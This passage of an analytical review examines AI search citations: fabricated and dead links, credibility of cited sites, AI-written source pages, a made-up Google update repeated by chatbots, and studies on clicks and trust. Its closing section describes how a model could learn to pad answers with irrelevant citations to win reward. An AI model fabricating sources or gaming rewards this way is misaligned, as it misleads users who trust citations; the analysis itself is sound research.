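Across all ten systems, between 3% and 13% of links were fabricated, and between 5% and 18% were either fabricated or dead. Dead links are the more forgivable fault, since they suggest that the system found a real page through an out-of-date index. GPT-4o had no dead links, so all of its failed links were apparently fabricated.

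Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents fabricate a larger share of their links than ordinary models with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. The agents' figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the links from agents. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than most of the ordinary models did.

They describe their figures as a lower bound, which doesn't seem right. If a real page closes and the archive never saved it, their method counts it as fabricated, which makes the figure too high. Slow pages can have the same effect. The team later opened 600 links that their program couldn't classify and found that 89% led to pages that were working or merely blocking the program. Other errors make the figure too low, such as when a website shows its home page for every invented address. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026)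 uses a more cautious version of the test. It calls a link fabricated only if the website explicitly reports that the page doesn't exist and the archive has no copy, and even then it treats the verdict as likely rather than certain. It puts timeouts and other unclear failures in a separate category.

The share of links that fail also varies by subject. On questions from ExpertQA, which Malaviya and colleagues built with specialists, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's health links failed, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links.

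Fabricated links look like the easiest of these problems to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers to 435 ExpertQA questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept suggesting addresses that the tool had already rejected. But the experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model could pass by replacing a fabricated link with a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim, and readers would no longer have a broken link to warn them.

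*BizSage* (2026) introduces a research system for business scholars and compares its references with those of rival systems. The paper reports that the rivals' lists contained only seven invented references, but about 40% of the real references from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. BizSage's developers ran the comparison and had an interest in the result. They reported no invented references among the system's own 894.

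### Whether AI Overviews cite reliable sites

Even when the link works and the page supports the claim, the reader has to decide whether to believe the page, and most people judge an unfamiliar page largely by the site it is on. Xu and colleagues compared the sites that Google's AI Overviews cited with the other sites on the first page of results. They used a published list that combines expert and public ratings to give each of about 11,500 sites a score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

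The overviews' sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page. Most of that gap seems to come from social media. Half of the first-page links led to sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the overviews' links. A first page in this study had about 32 links, though, and many people never get past the first few. When Xu and colleagues counted only the top of the page, the advantage disappeared:

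| First-page links counted | Average score of those links | Average score of the overview's sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First 3 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First 5 | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First 10 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

(The averages differ slightly from those above because this comparison gives each search equal weight.) On average, the overview cites slightly less reliable sites than people would have reached by clicking the top result, but more reliable ones than they would have found by browsing the whole page.

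By contrast, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search did. They analyzed 2.8 million search results that they collected in 2024 and 2025.

The two teams measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that sorts news outlets into broad classes. Xu and colleagues point out that such classes can group a careful newspaper with a partisan one, whereas a continuous score separates them. But when they repeated their own analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the overviews' sources still rated higher, so the choice of ratings can't fully explain the teams' different findings.

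The searches also differ, since Aral and colleagues used fixed sets of test questions and Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending in the spring of 2026. Google may have changed how it picks sources between the two studies. The treatment of social media could matter too. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between overviews and first pages on two other rating lists, and the gap in their own score nearly disappeared when they limited it to the sites on those lists, probably because the lists omit the big social platforms. If so, the overviews choose fewer Facebook posts than ordinary search does, but not better newspapers. Even that difference may not hold for other searches, since Agnoli and colleagues cite a study in which overviews relied on user-generated content more than ordinary results did.

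These scores aren't much help in checking a particular claim. They cover only 60% of the overviews' links and rate whole sites rather than individual pages. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little relation to whether those sources supported its claims (11% of claims had no proper support). About 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page of results, so scrolling down wouldn't show the reader how Google ranks them.

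### Pages written by AI

Some of the cited pages are themselves AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity each gave to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and a detection program called Pangram labelled 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated.

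Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because the researchers divided by all the pages it cited, including those whose text they couldn't read.

Detectors make mistakes, so Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram first. It flagged none of 200 texts that people had written before 2022. It caught all 200 texts that the researchers generated for the test, but missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If Pangram misses 31% of AI-written pages and never flags one written by a person, about 23% of the readable pages are AI-written, not 16%.

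It is generous to assume that the detector never flags a human-written page. It raised no false alarms in 200 texts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, in which case around 270 of the 3,056 labels would be wrong. The rate could be higher on today's web, where many people write a text themselves and then have a program translate or polish it. Some of the flagged pages, on a US government archive of medical research papers, may well be examples of this. Martinez (2026) also notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that the audit had not been peer-reviewed by July 2026.

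Labeling a page as AI-written does not show whether it is accurate, because a person can check such a page carefully and many human authors don't check their own work. The concern is that AI makes it very easy to publish a page on any subject, including one that nobody has researched.

Publishers also have a reason to write pages that AI systems will cite. Martinez describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote one of five documents that GPT-3.5 used to answer questions. Adding quotations raised that document's share of the answer, with earlier text counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. The experiment had no strong check that the added material was true. Martinez stresses that the model already had the document, so the experiment doesn't show that such changes help a page get found.

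### The September 2025 "Perspectives" update

In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimization (getting websites to rank well in search results), describes asking Perplexity for the latest news in her field. According to its answer, Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that favoured deeper expertise. A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks websites, and companies that depend on search traffic may spend a lot of money responding to one.

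Ray knew at once that something was wrong, because Google hadn't given its core updates names for years, it already had a search feature called Perspectives, and a real update would have filled her inbox. She opened Perplexity's two citations and found blog posts from two marketing agencies. Both described the update in confident detail, and according to Ray both were AI-generated and made up.

The pages were wrong, but they opened and supported the claim, so Perplexity would have received a perfect score in an audit of citation precision. Ray could tell they were wrong because she already knew the subject. A shop owner who followed the same links would have become more convinced of the claim.

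The second citation probably added no evidence. Ray suspects that one AI-written article invented the update and that other sites' programs copied it, which a reader can't see from the links. By the time she wrote her article in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were also describing the update as real. AI systems may also mistake copies for independent evidence. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly.

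In January 2026, Ray tested how little it takes to get AI systems to repeat a false story by publishing an AI-written post on her own site about another core update that never happened. The post included the detail that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated the story, including the pizza detail, and cited only her post. ChatGPT repeated it too, but warned that it didn't match Google's official communications. A BBC journalist, whose personal site had far fewer visitors than Ray's, wrote a post ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google's systems and ChatGPT repeated his claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

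ChatGPT's warning points to a check that a non-expert could have made. Google announces its core updates, so a reader could have looked for the announcement and found none. But the reader would have needed to know that Google makes such announcements, and neither the answer nor the cited pages mentioned this.

Google told the BBC that the hot-dog search fell into a "data void", meaning a topic that very few pages cover, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. That might have prevented the AI Overviews about the hot dogs and the pizza. It would be less likely to prevent the one about the "Perspectives" update, because several websites had written about the update by then.

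## Whether people open the sources: browsing records and surveys

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center see which web pages they visited. When a Google results page had an AI Overview, they clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. In the earlier table of how many errors a check can catch, a reader who looks 1 time in 100 catches 3.5 wrong claims in 1,000. The table's figures were invented, but that row may be close to how ordinary Google users behave.

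### What 900 people did after a Google search

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Pew team arrived at the 1%. The participants belonged to a panel recruited by postal address so that it would resemble the adult population. Software on their devices recorded the web address of every page they opened, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages.

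The records contained people's searches but not the results Google had shown them, so in April the researchers reran all 68,879 different searches and saved the results, including up to three of the sources cited in each overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 12,593 of the searches (18%) produced an overview. The researchers then used the next address in each person's record to work out what that person did after the search.

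| Next action | Pages with an overview (%) | Pages without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1 | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8 | 15 |
| Ended the browsing session | 26 | 16 |
| Searched again or went to another page | About 65 | About 69 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows. If overviews appeared in 18% of visits, as they did in 18% of searches, the 1% is only about 160 clicks on cited sources by the whole panel in a month.

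The 1% could be too low. The researchers counted only clicks that led to one of an overview's first three sources, the most that a desktop page showed until the reader expanded the list. A click on the fifth source would appear in a different row. Google may also have shown different sources in March than it did in April, or no overview in March, in which case the person had no overview sources to click on.

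One rule has the opposite effect. If a link appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, the researchers counted any click on it as a click on the overview's source. A person who ignored the overview and opened the same Wikipedia article from the results below could therefore count as having followed a citation.

The last row combines the missed clicks with new searches and visits unrelated to the results, so the size of the undercount is unknown. Two smaller studies described below suggest a rate of a few percent.

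The researchers counted people as having "ended the browsing session" if they left the browser for five seconds or more. That is long enough to glance at a text message, so some of these sessions may only have been interrupted.

The comparison between the two columns is also weak because overviews are more common for some kinds of searches than others. One appeared for 8% of one- or two-word searches, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website and will click through to it regardless of what else Google shows, while someone who asks when the clocks change may need only the date.

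Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that controlled for each search's length and wording and each person's habits. Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks on results and with people ending their sessions more often. The model didn't include the subject of the search or what the person wanted from it, so it can't establish that the overviews caused the difference.

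### What happened when researchers removed the overviews

A randomized experiment is a better test of cause. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports one with 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

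When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. The overviews therefore reduced these clicks by 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen have since revised to 39.8%. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected.

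The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews further down made no difference to clicks.

The experiment is good evidence that overviews reduce clicks, but it doesn't show that they make people check AI answers less. It counted clicks to any outside site from anywhere on the results page, including the overview's own links. The group without overviews had no AI answers to check, and most of its extra clicks probably came from people who had to open a page to get any answer.

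Losing those visits can still leave a non-expert worse off. The parent who asks about a bumped head might read no further than an overview that says to keep the child awake, when they might otherwise have opened the NHS page and read that the child may sleep. Wikipedia, where many people would otherwise have read the answer, also seems to have lost visits. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

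Agarwal and Sen say in a later summary of their experiment that links inside the overviews produced about 8% of all clicks, but they don't define "all clicks". If they mean clicks to outside sites on searches with an overview, people made about 3 clicks on cited sources per 100 such searches (0.38 × 0.08). If they mean clicks to outside sites on every search, the figure is nearer 10, because searches without overviews add many more clicks to the total. Both figures are above Pew's 1%, although one person can make several clicks after a single search.

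The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google (with or without an overview). The real difference may be larger, since the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. But many people in this group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy with AI answers, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

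### What people say they do

People report opening sources far more often than Pew's records suggest. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* surveyed 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Just over half had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the previous week. Of these, 8% said they always clicked through to the sources, 25% said often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

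The Reuters Institute says these survey responses are broadly in line with Pew's records, which is hard to accept. Suppose the 8% who said "always" were telling the truth, nobody else ever clicked, and everyone saw the same number of AI answers. People would then open a source for 8% of the answers, eight times Pew's figure. Adding the people who said "often" or "sometimes" would widen the gap.

The survey counted people and Pew counted visits, which could explain some of the gap. Suppose Ann sees 10 overviews in a month and opens a source for 5 of them, while Ben sees 490 and opens none. Half of these people click often, but only 1% of the overviews lead to a click. Habits do vary a great deal. In Chapekis and colleagues' model, a person one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking an ordinary search result. But the difference in counting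 would explain the whole gap only if people who click also saw far fewer overviews than everyone else, and the survey provides no evidence of that.

Memory probably explains more of the gap between surveys and browsing records. The average person in Pew's study visited a Google search page about 100 times in the month, and few people could say afterwards how many of those visits ended with a click on a cited source. They are more likely to remember opening a useful source than the dozens of times they read two lines and moved on. Some may also count clicks on the ordinary search results, which appear on the same page.

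Finally, people like to appear careful. A survey that asks how often they go to the source has a fairly obvious respectable answer.

The survey may still be useful for comparing groups, if they all exaggerate how often they click to a similar degree. Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people mainly used links to test answers they doubted, the difference should go the other way. The Reuters Institute suggests that people follow links to learn more, but also that those who click may come to trust the answers because the sources match. People who distrust an AI answer may also skip it and go straight to the search results, leaving them no answer to check.

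### Chatbots in 2026

A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a page of search results, so its citations are often the only links a user sees. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, said that 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources. The figures were 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

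The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported the 4% under a heading saying that almost nobody clicks through. Press Gazette instead cited the same report's finding that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through.

The 4% and 42% figures can both be correct. The 4% is a share of everyone in the survey, and only about 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the previous week; 42% of that 10% is 4.2%. Most of the difference between chatbots and search engines therefore reflects how few people get news from chatbots, as Ross Arguedas pointed out. The 42% is more relevant to whether users check sources, but it is also self-reported, and she warned that respondents may forget what they did or give the answer that sounds better.

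Respondents also gave their reasons for clicking, and those of chatbot users differ from what the Reuters Institute suggested about search in 2025. According to The Decoder, 44% of those who clicked through from chatbots said they wanted to verify facts and 43% to check the source, much higher shares than among users of search engines or social media. The most common reason, at 51%, was wanting more detail. People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely, so they may check answers more carefully than people who ask chatbots about other things, such as a rash.

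In a British survey by the polling company Ipsos, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The survey was part of a project by a publishers' association, which has an interest in showing that AI companies send its members few readers. But it covered ChatGPT users generally, while the 42% covers people who use chatbots for news, and that difference alone could explain the lower figure.

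The companies that run the chatbots can record these clicks, and a published count would be worth more than either survey.

### Researchers who say they check

Even academic researchers, who know why references matter and risk their reputations by citing a false one, don't always check them. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, many of them in computer security and AI, and received 94 valid responses. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 86.7% said they would look up an AI-supplied reference elsewhere even if it looked perfect, but 17.3% had cited a paper that an AI suggested without reading its full text. Of all respondents, 41.5% had copied a ready-made reference from the internet without checking it.

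Xu, Qiu and colleagues suspect that some respondents exaggerated how careful they are, citing the contrast between the 86.7% and the 41.5%. But both answers could be true, because a researcher could look up every reference a chatbot supplies and still have once pasted an entry from a publisher's website without reading it. Two thirds of those who admitted to copying said they did it rarely.

The respondents' answers about peer review are more convincing because they are less flattering to the respondents. Thirty who review papers said how often they had clicked a link in a submission's reference list to check that the cited paper existed. Two said frequently, 13 occasionally, 9 rarely and 6 never.

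Half of this small group of reviewers rarely or never looked at the references, even though reviewers have the expertise to judge a paper and are asked to find its faults. Journals and conferences seldom pay reviewers to open references or test whether they did. In that respect, reviewers are more like ordinary users than like the raters who trained GopherCite.

### Studies that watched people

In a few small studies, researchers have recorded what people do when they read AI answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The instructions didn't mention references. The students used references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Both rates were below 25% for every system.

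These students had been told to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to open a source than most users have. But 12 is a very small group, and many students already know the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Cursor movements also don't show when someone reads the name of a website on the screen and decides that it looks reliable.

The rates are also hard to interpret because the main text doesn't make clear whether they are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one source per answer on average, which would be quite diligent. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of the answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%.

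Goodwin's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* describes a study that recorded the screens and spoken comments of 70 American searchers. Each did eight Google searches, six of which produced an AI Overview. On phones, 19% of participants clicked a citation, compared with 7.4% on desktop computers.

Those percentages correspond to 8 of 42 people and 2 of 27. If each of those ten people clicked once, they opened a source for 10 of about 414 overviews, or 2.4%. The study could therefore be summarized as "one mobile user in five" or "one overview in forty", and the second is the one to compare with Pew's 1%. The participants also knew someone would watch the recordings, which may have made them more thorough than they are at home.

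The median participant scrolled through only 30% of an overview. Some unsupported claims do no harm, because nobody reads them, but someone who stops that early may miss a warning or qualification further down.

### What a missing click shows

When people don't open the sources, it is probably harmless in most cases. A person who asks when the clocks change and sees the date they expected gains nothing by opening a page. Someone who half remembers an actor's name will recognize it in the answer, and that is enough of a check.

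Some people also check without clicking on a citation. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, one respondent described reading an AI answer and then comparing it with another source. In Pew's records, this might appear as a click on an ordinary result or another search. The table above can't show how many people checked by any method, because about 65% of visits to pages with an overview fall into its last row.

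Readers who consult a source other than the one cited can catch errors they would miss by opening the citation, such as the invented Google update, but only if they pick a better source. In the study that Goodwin describes, a third of the people who left the overviews went to Reddit, YouTube or other forums, where they might find an expert's answer or the same mistake.

People may also open a cited page for reasons other than checking a claim, such as to see the photographs, buy the product or read the rest of a recipe. The number of clicks made to check a claim must therefore be smaller than the total, and only the Reuters Institute's survey of chatbot users gives even a rough idea of how much smaller.

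People may check more when the answer matters. Many respondents told the Reuters Institute that they treat AI answers as a first pass and look for confirmation, especially on subjects such as health and politics. Pew's average click rate of 1% neither confirms this nor rules it out. People could be checking important answers fairly often, but only if important questions are a small part of what they search for. Suppose 2% of the overviews people see concern a serious decision, and people open a cited source for a fifth of those. Those clicks would account for 0.4 percentage points of the overall click rate, which fits within Pew's 1%. If serious decisions made up 10% of overviews, checking at the same rate would account for 2 points, which is more than the total Pew found.

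The earlier table assumed that readers check right and wrong answers equally often, but they might be more likely to check the wrong ones. Suppose that one overview in ten is wrong, and that readers click a source in 1% of overviews, all of them wrong. They would then open a source for 10% of the wrong overviews and, with the same invented values as before, catch 3.5% of the errors. At a click rate of 3%, they could catch at most about 10%. Real readers can't pick out wrong answers that well, especially when they already believe the error.

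None of these studies recorded whether the answers people checked were wrong more often than the rest. Pew saved the text of the overviews and the clicks, so its researchers could compare the accuracy of overviews whose sources people opened with that of a random sample of the others. With only about 160 clicks, the result would be rough, but it would help show whether readers check the answers that most need it.

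## What citations do to trust: randomized experiments

Most people who read an AI answer never open its links, so the links affect them mainly by being there. Two randomized experiments in March 2024 measured this effect by showing people AI answers with and without links. In both, people trusted the answers with links slightly more.

### Zero, one or five citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the site cut to three sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations with every answer, and rated their trust from 1 to 10.

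The site produced citations by sending each finished answer to Google and taking the top results. The researchers call these citations "valid", but "relevant" is a safer word because a top result doesn't necessarily support the answer. Some participants instead got random links that the site had found for other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might come with a page about mortgages.

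| Citations shown | Average trust (1 to 10) | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Including any citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not clearly raise trust more than one, since the gap of 0.07 could easily be chance.

The analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as if they came from different people, although each participant gave about ten. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3 with each other (a figure assumed for illustration), the margins of error should be almost twice as wide, and the effect of having citations would only just remain statistically significant.

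### Whether random citations raise trust

Trust may not have risen when the citations were random, although according to the abstract it did. In the researchers' regression, having citations adds 0.394 points and having random ones subtracts 0.268, which leaves random citations 0.126 points above none. The researchers don't report a test of that difference. Its standard error is about 0.1 even if every rating is independent, so the true difference could be zero.

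The regression also doesn't match the averages in the table. Of the participants who saw citations, 110 saw relevant ones and 87 saw random ones. If those groups were 0.394 and 0.126 points above the group without citations, their combined average should be 0.28 points above it, but the difference in the table is 0.41. Demographic controls might explain some of the mismatch. The analysis may also have labelled people who saw no citations as "random" or "valid", which the study's three-by-two design would allow. In that case, the 0.268-point difference between relevant and random citations would partly compare people who had seen the same thing.

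Ding and colleagues report only one direct comparison, between answers with no citations and answers whose random citations people checked. Trust averaged 7.73 for the uncited answers and 7.55 for the checked ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This comparison also can't show whether random citations affect trust, because people chose which answers to check and may already have doubted those answers.

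Random citations probably raised trust a little among people who didn't look at them, but this experiment doesn't establish that. The finding that people trusted random citations less than relevant ones is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from the same regression.

### A larger experiment with Google's answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Participants read answers to nine searches, on subjects from gun control to adult vaccines. Everyone read the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, but each group saw it presented differently. Participants rated the answers on a 7-point scale for trust (an average of five questions) and for willingness to share them with a friend.

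The table compares each presentation with a plain AI answer that had no links.

| What the group saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Statements highlighted by certainty | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Share of users who found the answer helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |

The links had a small effect, about 0.07 standard deviations for trust. The analysis treats ratings from the same person as independent, but Li and Aral checked it by shuffling the group assignments 500 times and counting how often chance produced an effect as large. That gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, so the effects are probably real. The p-value for trust implies a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.17 points for that effect.

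The highlighting had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Statements were highlighted in green if Google had found similar content, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Unlike the links, the highlighting showed readers where evidence was missing without their having to open anything.

### Links that were broken or irrelevant

The best-known result of this experiment is that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. But the test was mild, because each participant saw only three answers with an invalid link, and each of those had just one among its valid links. The test covered seven of the nine answers. The invalid link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two.

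One bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.048 to a gain of 0.006. At worst, it cancelled about half of the trust that the links had added. For the two answers with an irrelevant link, the margin is much wider, from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of 0.12. Readers' dislike of irrelevant links could therefore have cancelled the whole benefit without the experiment detecting it. Nobody saw an answer in which every link was bad.

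A broken link looks like any other until someone clicks on it, so it is unsurprising that people didn't react to one. Li and Aral also looked at the first answer each person read, where people spent the most time, and found that a bad link there made no detectable difference to trust.

More worryingly, adding links significantly increased trust in an answer with a mistake that was visible in the title of its source. When the researchers collected Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation, it happened to recommend some policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

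### Who responds to links, and on which subjects

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among people who had never worked in technology. They also had more effect on Democrats than on Republicans. The paper's conclusion also lists people with little experience of AI among the most affected, but its results section reports no significant difference by how often people used AI.

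The education result matters most for a policy meant to help non-experts. People with less education may have the most to gain from a source they can check, but they also respond more to links they haven't checked.

Li and Aral found that links had a significant effect on trust for only three of the nine subjects: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources on subjective ones. This distinction doesn't explain Li and Aral's results very well, since links didn't significantly affect trust in the answer about how often adults need vaccines, which is a factual question. With nine subjects and a small average effect, some of the variation between subjects is probably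 chance.

### Do people check more when they trust less?

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Li and Aral found that people who had more trust in an answer clicked more and spent less time on the page. The two studies measured different things, so their results may not conflict.

In the first experiment, participants were counted as checking a citation if they moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). They didn't have to open the page, and some may have moved the mouse there by accident. Of the participants who had five citation numbers, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who had one.

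The second provides almost no evidence about whether people check sources. It counted every click on the page, including those people made to answer the six rating questions, and over 80% of the answers in this analysis had no source links to click on. A typical page received eight or nine clicks. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.11 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds, and trust accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in either.

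Neither study can show whether checking changes trust, because neither assigned people at random to check. In Ding and colleagues' study, doubt may have led people to check the citation, seeing an unrelated address may have made them doubt the answer, or an odd answer may have caused both the doubt and the checking. Telling a random half of the participants to open the source would separate these explanations. People who checked a random citation didn't trust later answers any less, though few people did this.

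The relationship between trust and clicking could also be positive across people but negative within one person. Someone who generally trusts AI answers may open more sources than a sceptic does, but open them mostly for the answers she doubts. That would fit the Reuters Institute's survey, in which people who trusted AI answers reported clicking more.

Li and Aral assigned the links at random, so they can show that links changed behaviour. Per answer, people shown links clicked 0.33 more times and spent 5.9 seconds longer than people shown none. If every extra click was on a source, they opened about one source for every three answers, far above the 1% Pew found. But the participants were paid, and the extra time faded after the first three answers.

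### From a trust rating to a belief

Both experiments asked people how much they trusted an answer, which may not predict what they do with it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the claims in an AI's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported lower trust than with an ordinary interface (by 0.44 standard deviations), but how much they relied on the AI's text did not change significantly. This suggests that trust can fall without reliance falling too, although a study this small could easily miss a modest change, and some participants had little time to edit.

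If trust does carry over into belief, even a small rise could matter. Suppose readers accept an answer when their trust passes a threshold near the average. A rise of 0.07 standard deviations would then make them accept about 30 more of every 1,000 wrong claims, and about 30 more of every 1,000 right ones. By comparison, in the earlier table of errors caught by checking, a reader who checks 1 time in 100 catches 3.5 of every 1,000 wrong claims, and one who checks 1 time in 10 catches 35.

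For readers who check as rarely as Pew's panel, the links could therefore do more harm by making wrong answers convincing than good by exposing them. The estimate is very rough. Uncertainty about the trust effect alone gives a range of about 3 to 55 extra wrong claims, and the number would be lower if most readers are far from the threshold.

### What users vote for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from people using AI search for their own purposes. On the study's website, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and can vote for the better one. The site gathered 12,652 votes in seven weeks of 2025.

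The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that answer A beats answer B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, x is the difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how much that feature matters. For citations, β was 0.209, so between equally strong models, an answer one standardized unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time. For length, β was 0.334, which gives 58%.

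For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to label each cited page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a β of 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational, and longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, so some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations could be a preference for longer answers. When they examined the "irrelevant" cases, they found some loosely related sources and some claims that differed only subtly from the cited page. A reader could open such a page and still think it supported the answer. The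 votes do suggest that readers penalize a model very little for a citation that almost supports its claim.

The votes are also a poor guide to factual accuracy. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro won 67% of its contests and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with search won 29%, but on 500 questions from SimpleQA they scored 91.8% and 91.2%. Most of what people ask on the site isn't simple fact-finding, so voters may have had good reasons other than accuracy on short factual questions to prefer Perplexity's model.

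### How a model could learn to decorate its answers

Companies can use votes like these to train models. If they do, a model could learn to add citations without getting better at supporting its claims:

1. Users compare two answers and vote, usually without opening the sources.
2. A reward model trained on the votes finds that answers with more links tend to win, and the votes give it little reason to care what the linked pages contain.
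3. Training for a higher reward therefore pushes the model towards answers with more links.
4. Attaching a loosely related page is easier than finding one that supports the claim, and it earns almost as much. The model does more of what is easy.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for every link. An answer with two sentences and one supporting link in each gets 0.6 for its links. Adding an irrelevant link to each sentence doubles that to 1.2 and makes the answer look better researched. Citation recall stays at 100%, but citation precision falls to 50%.

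This account is an inference, as Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a model on their votes. The closest test concerns formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added examples that favoured lists to a reward model's training data, where they made up only 0.7% of the data. In pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, the reward model's preference for the list rose from 51% to 77.5%. When the researchers trained a language model with reward models biased in this way, it used more lists and bold text. Its use of both also rose with a reward model they hadn't deliberately biased, so the added examples didn't cause all of the increase.

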